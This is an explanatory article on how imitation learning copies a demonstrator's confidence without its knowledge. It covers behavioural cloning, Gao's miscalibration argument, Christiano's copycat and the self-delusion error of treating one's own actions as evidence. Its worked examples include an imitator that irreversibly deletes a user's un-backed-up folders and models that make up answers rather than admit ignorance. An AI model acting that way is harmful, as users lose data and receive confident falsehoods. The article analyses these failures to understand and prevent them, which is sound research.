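# Calibration of uncertainty about a demonstrator's goals in imitation learning

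## Imitation, goals and what it means to be calibrated

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of another agent's behaviour. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than defining what it means to do it well. Researchers used it to steer vehicles decades ago, and chatbot training usually includes a stage that works the same way.

Imitation learning has a weakness even when the copying is accurate. People act on knowledge of what they want, and often on other facts that no record contains. A system that copies their behaviour well also copies the decisiveness that came with this knowledge, but doesn't gain the knowledge itself. Calibrating uncertainty about a demonstrator's goals means making such a system act with no more confidence than its own information supports.

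The demonstrator is the agent, usually a person, whose recorded behaviour is the training data. Much of the literature calls this agent the "expert". The imitator is the system that learns from that data. Each follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A hidden variable is something, such as a goal or a private fact, that influenced the demonstrator's actions but that the imitator does not see.

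Suppose an office keeps a log of managers' requests, which all read "dinner for two on Friday, please", and the booking a secretary made for each. There are two restaurants nearby, one Italian and one Thai. The secretary has worked with the managers for years, knows who likes which, and books without asking. The log does not show who sent each request. The manager's taste, which determines the secretary's goal each time, is therefore a hidden variable for a system that learns from the log.

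### Copying recorded actions

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to give the demonstrator's recorded actions the highest possible probability. For $N$ recorded episodes of $T$ steps each, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi\big(a_t^{i}\mid s_t^{i}\big)$$

where $s_t^i$ is the situation at step $t$ of episode $i$, $a_t^i$ is the action the demonstrator took there, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives the formula from the likelihood of a whole episode. That likelihood is a product of the probabilities of the demonstrator's choices and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because no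 choice of policy changes them.

If 60 of 100 bookings in the office log were Italian, a policy that books Italian with probability $p$ scores $60\log p + 40\log(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=0.6$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a cloned policy matches the frequencies in the log. Cloning gets no information about how sure the demonstrator was on any one occasion. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts this with knowledge distillation, where one neural network learns from another's full output. At a crossroads, the distilled network might receive "80% right, 20% left", while an imitator receives only the turn that the driver took.

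Language models fit the same description. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the situation, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on example answers, raising the sum of each token's log-probability given everything before it. This is the formula above, so *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the procedure as behaviour cloning. When people wrote the answers, they are the demonstrators, and they may have known things about the subject or the answer's purpose that the prompt leaves out. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that "learns to copy the path the expert took" without learning why the path was good.

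However, developers commonly use fine-tuning to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Ouyang and colleagues, who started from human-written demonstrations and then trained on human feedback. This later training may or may not remove a fault in the cloned model.

### Calibrated forecasts, calibrated conduct

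Calibration is primarily a property of probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days she gives a 60% chance of rain, on 30% of the days she gives 30%, and so on for every probability she uses. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows why this helps anyone who has to act on a forecast. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that threshold to it directly.

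Real forecasts are imperfectly calibrated but can still be useful. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million rain forecasts against records from 734 American weather stations. The National Weather Service's three-day forecasts for the warm season averaged 15.8%, while rain or other precipitation came 21.9% of the time. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because the service does not display a 0% chance and seldom displays 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as zero. Even so, the forecasts had a squared error 22% smaller than that of announcing the long-run average every day, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for planning a picnic.

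Two calibrated forecasters can also give different probabilities for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, because they sort days into different groups. In imitation, likewise, a secretary who is certain that a manager wants Italian food and a newcomer who puts it at 60% may both be calibrated relative to the information they have. The newcomer would go wrong only by adopting the secretary's certainty without having the same information.

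A system that learns by imitation can be calibrated in more than one sense. It is calibrated as a predictor if its probabilities match how often the demonstrator takes each action. Behavioural cloning aims for this, and sometimes it is enough. For example, *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on human responses to stand in for fallible inventory managers, and a stand-in should make the managers' mistakes.

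The system's own conduct is a separate matter. It is calibrated as an actor if it acts, asks and hedges as its own knowledge warrants, whatever the demonstrator knew. This stretches the word, since conduct is not a probability, but decision theory supplies a standard. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, describes an agent that makes an observation $o$ and must choose an action $a$ while the relevant state $s$ stays hidden. The agent should form a posterior $p(s\mid o)$, meaning the probabilities of the possible states after taking the evidence into account, and then choose

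$$a^*(o)=\arg\max_a \sum_s p(s\mid o)\,u(s,a)$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ if the state is $s$. The possible actions may include abstaining, or deferring to a person. So the right conduct depends on the stakes as well as the evidence: how bad a mistake would be, and what a question costs.

The system's beliefs about the demonstrator's goal are calibrated if, among all the cases in which it gives some goal a 60% chance, that goal is the true one 60% of the time. These beliefs are harder to check than predictions of actions, because a log records every action but somebody has to reveal the goal.

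The policy cloned from the office log predicts the secretary well but acts badly. It books Italian 60% of the time and Thai 40%, and it never asks, because the secretary never did. Nobody who sees only the request could predict the secretary better. But if the clone takes over the job, it picks a restaurant at random and gets $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6$, or 48%, of bookings wrong. If a wrong booking causes ten units of annoyance and a question causes one, the clone causes 4.8 units per request on average. Booking Italian every time would cause 4, and asking every time would cause 1. With these stakes, a system should ask unless it is at least 90% sure of the manager's taste. A 60-to-40 belief about that taste would be perfectly calibrated, so only the clone's conduct is at fault. Leo Gao's post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* uses cases like this one to make a general argument against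 cloning.

Unlike behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning produces a separate description of what the demonstrator wanted. From behaviour, it infers a reward function, which describes what an agent wants by giving states or actions numerical scores. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference between the methods as one between "how" an expert solves a task and "why" the expert behaves that way. A system with a reward function can work out its own actions, even in circumstances the demonstrator never met. More than one reward function may fit the same behaviour, so Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a posterior over reward functions, and that posterior can be overconfident.

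### Missing data and missing information

The estimate that 60% of bookings are Italian has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 log entries, and about half a point with 10,000. More demonstrations reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about what the manager who just sent a message wants. That stays at 60 to 40 however long the log grows, because the log doesn't contain the information that would settle it.

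The usual theory of imitation assumes that this second problem doesn't arise. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) explain that, under this assumption, the imitator can observe everything the expert could, so enough demonstrations recover the expert's policy. They add that realistic systems rarely meet this condition.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) illustrates the gap with a system that learns to price airline tickets from past prices. The airline's staff knew of seasonal patterns and outside events that the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs also affected the prices, but the staff did not know those costs when they set their margins. The imitator can observe none of these factors, but only the seasonal patterns and events gave the staff grounds for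 confidence that the imitator lacks. The operating costs are noise that makes the staff's intentions harder to infer.

Shao and colleagues argue that an imitator can then get closest to the expert by averaging the expert's policy over what it cannot observe, given the history so far. An average is a sensible compromise for a ticket price, but there is no midpoint between two restaurants to book, so the averaged policy is the 60-to-40 lottery again. The history can help a great deal. For example, if the log grouped requests by sender, a manager's earlier bookings would provide most of the information the system needs for Friday.

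Statisticians make a similar distinction, calling uncertainty "epistemic" if more data would remove it and "aleatoric" if it comes from the randomness of the process. By that usage the doubt about the restaurant is aleatoric, although nothing about it is random to the manager. According to *JUCAL* (2026), collecting more samples reduces the epistemic part, while recording more features of each sample reduces the aleatoric part, and the boundary between the two depends on what counts as a single observation.

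*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a simple construction that the standard definitions conflict. A hidden fair coin has landed heads or tails. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are flips of other, unrelated coins. The system must predict a label at a second place, where the label always shows how the hidden coin landed. A million more samples from the first place would leave the system exactly as uncertain as before, but one sample from the second would remove the uncertainty. The same is true in imitation learning. Whether new evidence removes an uncertainty depends on where the evidence comes from, so asking the manager one question can resolve an uncertainty that ten thousand more bookings would not.

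### A different fault: errors that accumulate

Behavioural cloning is better known for another failing, which is that its errors compound. An imitator that makes a small mistake can land in a situation the demonstrations never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step in the demonstrator's own situations can grow to as much as $T^2\varepsilon$ over a task of $T$ steps. In simulated mazes, Tagor and colleagues found that a variant of cloning reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate when a run took about 300 steps, 71.2% at about 700, and 30.8% on a task of more than 1,000 steps with a different simulated body.

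Researchers are still studying how bad the growth must be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training on log-probability can reduce it to linear when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. For continuous actions such as steering, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that it can be exponential. These results all concern imperfect copies, but the secretary's clone copies perfectly and still gets 48% of bookings wrong, on the first step and in the most familiar situation in the log.

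### What could count as evidence

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves limits on the risk from an imitator that hands the choice back to the demonstrator when its plausible models of that demonstrator make different predictions. The proof assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers, and no proof can establish whether that holds for a real person.

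In simulations, researchers write the goal themselves, so they can compare a system's beliefs with the truth, but the simulated demonstrator behaves much more consistently than any person. Training experiments on language models can test whether unjustified confidence appears in the kind of systems people use, and whether a change in the training data causes or corrects it, but researchers have to estimate what information the model already had. Tests with people most directly address the practical question of whether a system asks when it should and whether its questions help. They are also the hardest to score, because a person may not have settled on a goal before the system asks.

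## The argument that copying behaviour copies unearned confidence

Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a 2021 post, argues that a cloned policy has the wrong level of confidence whenever the demonstrator knows more or less than the imitator does. People seldom ask about things they already know, so if demonstrators have more common sense than the system learning from them, their records will contain fewer common-sense questions than the system needs to ask. Cloning trains the system to ask such questions only as often as the demonstrators did.

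### Guessing, then acting as if the guess were knowledge

Let $o$ be what the imitator observes, $z$ the hidden variable and $a$ the action. The demonstrator sees both $o$ and $z$, and acts according to $p(a\mid o,z)$. The imitator sees only $o$, so cloning leads it to an average over the possible values of $z$, as in the airline example:

$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_z p(z\mid o)\,p(a\mid o,z)$$

Here $p(z\mid o)$ is the probability of each hidden value given the observation. Before Gao's post, *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proved the equivalent result for a student that learns from a teacher with privileged information, which the teacher has during training and the student lacks afterwards.

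A program can draw an action from this average in two ways. It can compute the sum and draw from the resulting probabilities, or it can draw a value of $z$ from $p(z\mid o)$ and then draw an action from $p(a\mid o,z)$, as the demonstrator would after observing that value. Any given action is as likely under one procedure as under the other, so nobody could distinguish them by their outputs. Gao concludes that a cloned policy in effect guesses the missing information and then acts as confidently as somebody who had seen it. The equivalence concerns only behaviour, so a neural network need not carry out those two steps internally.

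The formula also explains why the imitator doesn't ask. If the demonstrator always knows $z$, the probability of asking is zero in every term of the sum, so the imitator never asks. If the demonstrator sometimes forgets $z$ and asks in 5% of cases, the imitator will also ask in 5% of cases. But unless something in $o$ shows when the demonstrator had forgotten, the imitator's questions will be unrelated to how unsure it is.

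### A summary or a translation

Suppose an assistant receives documents from colleagues with the message "the usual, please". In 70% of cases the colleague wants a summary, and in 30% a translation. The assistant knows which one each colleague wants, and so never asks. A system then learns from a log that contains the documents, the messages and the assistant's work, but not who sent each document.

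For this system, $z$ is the colleague's goal, and the probability of a summary is $0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7$. The imitator therefore reproduces the assistant's 70/30 split exactly. But as with the restaurant bookings, its choice does not depend on what the particular colleague wants. It serves the right goal with probability $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.49+0.09$, or 58%, whereas the assistant was right every time.

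Each correct piece of work scores 1, each wrong one scores 0, and each question subtracts 0.1 from the score. The table compares three ways of behaving in this office and in one where 95% of colleagues want a summary.

| Conduct | 70% want a summary | 95% want a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the assistant | 0.58 | 0.905 |
| Always summarise | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Always ask first | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first office, the imitator falls 0.32 short of the best conduct. It loses 0.12 of that by choosing at random when it could always make the more likely guess. An engineer can fix this without retraining by having the system always take its most probable action. The other 0.20 is lost because the imitator never asks, and the same fix doesn't recover it because the imitator gives asking zero probability. In the second office, asking loses more than it gains, so a system with well-calibrated conduct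 would ask only in the first office, while the imitator asks in neither.

A system needs the figure of 0.1 to decide between them, but the log doesn't contain it, because nobody interrupted a colleague and recorded how annoying the interruption was. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) addresses this by starting from a prior, a set of probabilities chosen in advance, over the penalty for exploring states that the expert had no need to visit. The designer has to supply that prior because a well-informed expert's demonstrations don't show how large the penalty is.

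### Looking before acting

The argument applies to every way of gathering information, not only asking. Weihs and colleagues describe a game with several doors. The first opens with a fixed code and always gives a reward of 1. One of the others, chosen anew each time, gives a reward of 2, and the rest each give a loss of 2. The expert knows where the reward of 2 is, so it goes to that door and never types the code. With four doors, an imitator picks at random among the three it has seen the expert use, and loses two-thirds of a point on average. With ten doors, it loses about 1.6. An agent that recognized it didn't know the right door would use the code and collect 1 every time, but the expert never demonstrates this.

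Their other example is a corridor with a goal at one end. The agent starts in the middle and can see only one square to either side. It should pick a direction, walk until the end comes into view, and turn round if the goal isn't there. The expert knows where the goal is and goes straight to it, half the time to the left and half to the right. The imitator therefore steps left or right with equal probability from the middle squares, as if it knew the goal was on the left at one moment and on the right at the next. In a corridor of nine squares, a sensible agent sees an end after three steps, while the imitator takes nine on average. With 21 squares, the sensible agent takes nine steps and the imitator averages 81. An imitator that remembers its own steps can settle on a direction, but it may do so by treating its first step as evidence of where the goal is.

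*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) shows that the fault disappears if, given what the imitator sees, nothing else the demonstrator sees affects the demonstrator's action. For example, an assistant who knows every colleague's birthday does no harm to a system that learns to summarise from them, because birthdays don't affect the summaries. Knowledge of the colleague's goal fails the condition almost by definition, because a goal is something that affects what the demonstrator does.

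### Knowing more, and calculating worse

The opposite mismatch occurs when the imitator knows more than the demonstrator. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* predicts that the imitator will then gather information it doesn't need and disregard it, making a decision as poor as the demonstrator's. For example, an assistant who reads no Portuguese might send every Portuguese letter to a colleague for an explanation before filing it. A system that imitates the assistant would learn to send the letters too, even if it reads Portuguese. Gao considers this mismatch less dangerous because it mostly wastes time, but it could lead people to underestimate what a system can do. The same system may be overconfident on one subject and overcautious on another.

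An imitator can copy unearned confidence even when it sees every fact the demonstrator sees, because the hidden variable can be the result of a calculation that only the demonstrator can do. Suppose a calculator is available but takes a little effort to use, and the demonstrator, who is good at mental arithmetic, works out 37 × 46 without it. The imitator sees the same numbers, and they determine the answer, so in information-theoretic terms it lacks nothing. But if it is bad at multiplication, it is uncertain about the answer in practice, and it will still use the calculator only as often as the demonstrator did.

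Modern language models have trouble deciding when they need a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let seven models decide when to search the web while describing people, places and other entities. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the items and scored 0.85, the same as it scored without searching. Searching on the right 39% would have raised its score to 0.94, though those items could be identified perfectly only in hindsight. Mistral's model never searched, although its best rate was 51%, and a small Llama model always searched, although its best rate was 57%. Small classifiers that read the models' internal states were generally better than the models' own reports at predicting when a model needed help. So the models contained some relevant information that did not determine what they did.

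Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found a similar mismatch in mathematics. The model Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved unaided more than 90% of the time, and often made none on problems it could hardly ever solve. Instructions don't seem to fix this. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompts that discourage tool use also reduce it on hard tasks, where the model needs the help.

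These results fit the calculator argument, but they are weak evidence for it because all these models went through several stages of training, and nobody compared their rates of tool use with those of their demonstrators. Zeng and colleagues also found that training that rewarded only correct final answers made the overuse worse, a cause unrelated to imitation. Gao expects reinforcement learning to restore calibration in principle, but whether it can depends on what the reward measures.

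Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) retells a parallel argument about facts by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. Suppose developers train a model to reproduce a correct answer that a person wrote. If the model already holds the fact, it learns to retrieve it. If it doesn't, it may only memorise that answer, but if it generalises, it learns to give answers for which it has no basis. Goldberg adds that a model trained on a stronger model's answers should pick up both of the faults that Gao describes. It will make up answers where only the stronger model had the facts, and it may decline questions that it could have answered but the stronger model couldn't.

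### A failure without symptoms

Gao thinks the worst feature of the fault is that designers get no warning when they forget to give the system some piece of information. The system guesses, and produces what the demonstrator would have produced had the guess been right. For example, a colleague who wanted a summary gets a competent translation with no sign of doubt.

Comparing the system's work with new entries in the assistant's log doesn't help either. An engineer who does this will find the same 70/30 split and correctly conclude that the copy is excellent.

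### The copycat and the blocks

Some years before Gao's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examined a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He wrote in *Against mimicry* that the idea is attractive because a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. But he thought the idea was seriously flawed.

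Christiano's main example concerns ability. A person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only in ten seconds, and it can knock the pile over just as the person does. Because the person never stacks slowly, a robot that does so never matches the person, while a robot that always fails matches 5% of the time. He points out that many natural measures of similarity therefore favour always failing, including the cloning objective. The robot can't reproduce the fast stacks and the record contains no slow ones, so any probability it gives to stacking slowly is wasted, and it maximises its score by failing every time.

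The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. Similarly, the imitator should ask a colleague what "the usual" means, but the assistant never asks. In both cases the demonstrations don't include what the imitator should do, because the demonstrator and imitator differ in skill in the first case and in knowledge in the second. A measure that treated a slow stack as almost the same as a fast one would solve the robot's problem, but whoever chose that measure would already have to know that the person cares more about the stack than the speed.

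Christiano considered differences in knowledge and didn't think they were serious. He wrote that the human's additional inputs "will be naturally absorbed into the prediction problem", since the system can predict the human's behaviour from whatever its own sensors show. This is correct for prediction, and the formula above describes exactly how it happens, with the system averaging over what it can't see. The problem arises when the system acts on the prediction. In the summary-or-translation example, the imitator has absorbed the assistant's extra knowledge as well as any system could, and it still serves the wrong goal 42% of the time.

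This also weakens the promise that the copycat never does anything its user wouldn't. A user might routinely delete old folders, but only those she remembers backing up, which is 80% of them. A copycat that can't see the backups will delete 80% of all the old folders, including 80% of those with no other copy. Although deleting folders is routine for her, the copycat permanently destroys 16% of her old folders that she would have kept.

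An imitator that loses folders every day might still be safe in the narrower sense that it doesn't threaten humanity with extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could pose this threat, and reject them all.

### "It is calibrated in its own sense"

One reply to Gao is that the word "miscalibrated" is wrong, because the imitator is perfectly calibrated as a predictor.

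There is good evidence that language models trained only to predict text are calibrated at the level of meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked a model the same question many times and grouped the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. For models with no later training, that share was close to the proportion of questions the model got right, provided the model answered without first reasoning step by step. They argue that this is because miscalibration is an easy error for training to remove. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it had 70% confidence, shifting some probability away from its most probable answers would improve its predictions.

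So the uncertainty is reflected in the spread of possible outputs, even though no single output shows it. This part of the reply is right, and it is useful because an engineer could run the imitator a hundred times on the same document, count about 70 summaries and 30 translations, and have the system ask the colleague which they want.

The method only works if different actions indicate different goals. Suppose another assistant always writes summaries, 70% of them as paragraphs and 30% as bullet points, because users accept either. The clone's outputs split as before, but here asking which format to use would be a nuisance. The sum $p(a\mid o)$ mixes uncertainty about the goal with the demonstrator's indifference between actions, and no amount of sampling can separate them. Separating them requires a model of how goals lead to actions.

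Calibration as a predictor can also conflict with good conduct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict. Their training text answers each question either correctly or with "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays appear only once in that text, they expect a model that has learned to predict the text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these mistakes by saying "I don't know" whenever it didn't know, but it would then say so more often than the writers did, and would no longer be calibrated as a predictor. More text could supply the missing birthdays, unlike the colleague's goal, but in both cases the objective favours a guess over an admission of ignorance, because the people who produced the data mostly knew what the model doesn't.

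The objection is therefore right about the word, but it leaves Gao's argument standing, because that argument concerns calibration as an actor.

### "Then tell it everything"

The other common reply is that designers should include whatever the demonstrator knew in the system's context, the material it receives before it acts. If $o$ includes the colleague's goal, then $p(z\mid o)$ is 1 for that goal and 0 for the other, and the sum reduces to a single term. The imitator then does what the assistant would have done, based on the same information. Gao accepts that this would work in theory.

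He objects on practical grounds that people rely on a vast amount of knowledge they never state, and that designers can't supply what they don't notice. Supplying some of it would still help. If naming the sender made one goal 95% likely, the clone would be right 90.5% of the time instead of 58%. But the remaining errors would still come without warning, and because they are rarer, people may stop checking for them. Extra context also doesn't help in the arithmetic case, where the system has all the facts but can't work out what follows from them.

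Designers can also close the gap by limiting what the demonstrator knows. Mammadov and colleagues do this in simulations where the teacher is a trained program. In one of them, the teacher sees every neighbouring square, while the student sees only three squares ahead and has to turn to look around. An ordinary teacher never turns, so the student can't learn to turn by copying it. Their method translates what the teacher and student see into a common code that keeps only the information available to both, and trains the teacher to act on that code alone. They also had to prevent the teacher's rewards from influencing the code, which otherwise filled up with information only the teacher had.

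Designers can't make demonstrators forget what they know, but they can choose what demonstrators see. If the senders' names were removed from the documents, an assistant would have to ask what "the usual" meant, and the log would then contain those questions. Developers can also edit written demonstrations afterwards. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes rewriting training answers so that they contain only claims the model could already recall consistently. The trained model made up fewer facts, but it also covered less and refused more questions that it could have answered.

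An imitator can sometimes get the missing information as it works. A colleague who receives a translation instead of a summary will probably complain, and the system can do better with the next document. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that an imitator that uses the whole history can eventually match the expert's average performance, as long as the history reveals the hidden facts and early mistakes can be corrected. This gives Christiano's "naturally absorbed" claim some support for long tasks that meet these conditions, but none for irreversible mistakes such as deleting a folder. The result applies only to imitators that train on the situations their own actions lead to. Methods that learn only from the expert's recorded histories, such as behavioural cloning, struggled even when both conditions held.

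## How a system comes to treat its own actions as evidence

A policy trained by behavioural cloning learns from histories of the demonstrator's actions, but in use its history contains its own actions. It treats both as evidence about the goal, although only the actions of a demonstrator who knows the goal provide any, and the policy may be guessing. It can therefore guess a goal, act on the guess, and then count the action as evidence that the guess was right. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion.

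### The prize and the frog

The simplest example is a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. A system learns from a log of the boxes the expert opened and what was inside. The log omits what the expert knew, so the position of the prize is a hidden variable.

The system predicts this expert as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, the system gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the system infers that the prize is there and predicts a prize with certainty, which is always correct.

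Now the system plays the game itself. It still gives each box a 1/2 probability of holding the prize, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then makes the same inference as before, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have become just as certain about box 2 had it picked that one, but half the time the box it picks will hold a frog.

The inference from the expert's action worked because the position of the prize determined which box the expert opened, but the prize had no influence on the system's random pick. In the theory of causation, an action is an intervention, written $do(a)$, if something outside its usual causes sets it, so it carries no evidence about those causes. If the system treats its pick as an intervention, its belief about box 1 stays at 1/2, and so does its prediction of a prize.

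Let $z$ be the hidden variable, $a$ the action, and $r$ the result that the system sees afterwards. Conditioning on the action means treating it as an ordinary observation, which gives the posterior

$$P(z\mid a,r)=\frac{P(z)\,P(a\mid z)\,P(r\mid z,a)}{\sum_{z'}P(z')\,P(a\mid z')\,P(r\mid z',a)}$$

Intervening gives

$$P(z\mid do(a),r)=\frac{P(z)\,P(r\mid z,a)}{\sum_{z'}P(z')\,P(r\mid z',a)}$$

The formulas differ only in the factor $P(a\mid z)$, the probability that the demonstrator would have taken this action for each value of the hidden variable. Suppose the system opens box 1 and finds a frog. Treating the action as an intervention correctly gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning on the action gives zero divided by zero, because the system's model assigns zero probability to what happened. A frog in box 1 rules out a prize there, and an expert would never have opened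 box 1 if the prize were in box 2.

As Ortega and colleagues stress, calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. Probabilities alone cannot determine which formula is right. In a different game, a host might wait to see which box the player opens and then slip the prize into it. The player's choice would then determine where the prize is, so a player who had just picked box 1 should be certain of finding it there.

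The idea is older than their report. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008; journal version 2010) describes a statistician who observes one value from an unknown source, updates her model, and uses the model to simulate a second value. She would not update on the second value, because she generated it herself. If the source then takes her simulated value as input and produces a third value that depends on it, she needs her own value to interpret the third, although hers is still not evidence about the source. A system that intervenes therefore still has to account for its own action. In the second formula, $a$ disappears as evidence but remains in $P(r\mid z,a)$, as part of the situation that produced the result.

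### The same error about a goal

A goal can take the place of the prize. In the office where 70% of colleagues want a summary and 30% a translation, the assistant never starts a summary for somebody who wants a translation. If the imitator starts to summarise and conditions on having done so, its belief that the colleague wants a summary becomes

$$\frac{0.7\times1}{0.7\times1+0.3\times0}=1$$

The system's probability stays at 0.7 if it treats its own action as an intervention. Conditioning on the action as evidence removes the 30% chance of being wrong from its estimate as soon as the work begins, and that chance was the reason to check with the colleague.

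The error also affects what the system learns from the colleague's reaction. Suppose the colleague looks at the summary and writes "is this all?", as would 10% of those who wanted a summary and 60% of those who wanted a translation. If the system treats its action as an intervention, the probability that the colleague wanted a summary falls from 70% to $0.07/(0.07+0.18)$, or 28%. If it conditions on its action, the probability stays at 100%, because it has already given the alternative a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Allowing for occasional slips by the assistant makes little difference. If the assistant had started the wrong kind of work 2% of the time, conditioning would give 99% before the complaint and 95% after it.

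*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes a more dangerous case. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice they can't see. A self-driving car that learns from them without access to the forecast could then conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice on the road.

### Acting over many rounds

When a task has many steps, the system should treat all its past actions as interventions and all past results as observations. If the hidden variable stays the same throughout, the probability of the next action is

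$$P(a_{t+1}\mid do(a_{1:t}),r_{1:t})=\sum_z P(a_{t+1}\mid z,a_{1:t},r_{1:t})\,P(z\mid do(a_{1:t}),r_{1:t})$$

where $a_{1:t}$ and $r_{1:t}$ are the actions and results so far. The belief about $z$ is proportional to its starting probability times the probability of each result:

$$P(z\mid do(a_{1:t}),r_{1:t})\ \propto\ P(z)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(r_i\mid z,a_{1:i},r_{1:i-1})$$

A program can follow this rule without computing the sum. It draws a value of $z$ from its current belief, does what the demonstrator would do if that value were true, observes the result, updates its belief on that result alone, and repeats. This is Thompson sampling, a method of learning by trial and error. Its first round is the same guess-then-act procedure that Gao attributes to cloned policies. The two differ after that because a Thompson sampler's guess has no effect on its belief.

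Ortega and Braun derived the rule from an engineering problem. A designer has a good controller for each of several environments but doesn't know which environment the machine will face. They looked for the single controller whose behaviour stays closest, on average, to that of the controller built for the actual environment. The answer is a weighted mixture of the designer's controllers. The weights change after every action and every observation if past actions count as ordinary data, but only after observations if past actions count as interventions.

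They prove that a machine following this rule eventually behaves like the right specialist if two conditions hold. First, the evidence must not fluctuate too much from one run to another. Second, if two hypotheses predict the same results for as long as the machine behaves correctly, they must imply the same behaviour. Hypotheses about goals can easily violate the second condition. If colleagues who wanted a translation thank the system for its summary as politely as everyone else, the results never distinguish the goals, and the belief stays at 0.7.

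Ortega and colleagues illustrate the sequential case with a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The system is given these figures but not told which lever is best. The table shows how the probability it assigns to lever 3 being the best changes if it happens to pull that lever and wins nothing.

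| Probability that lever 3 is best | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After it pays nothing | 33% | 7.7% |
| After five such failures in a row | 89% | 0.1% |

When the system conditions on its own pulls as if the expert had made them, each pull of lever 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best lever, relative to any other lever, by six, because the expert pulls the best lever six times as often as any other. Each failure divides those odds by only three. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds, and the system grows more confident in lever 3 even though it has never paid.

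The report shows three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, one run pulled the same poor lever 19 times, another settled on a different poor lever, and the third happened to settle on the best. With intervening, all three runs had moved to the best lever by the end, and 25 of their last 30 pulls were on it. That rate is higher than the system can sustain, because it is imitating an expert who pulls the best lever 60% of the time.

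*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* applies both kinds of posterior to many versions of this game, with 2,000 rounds each. The intervening learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The conditioning learner matched the expert in some versions, but a slight change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could leave it repeating its first random choice indefinitely, a failure called "latching" in the paper. A system that passes a test in one setting may therefore latch in a very similar one.

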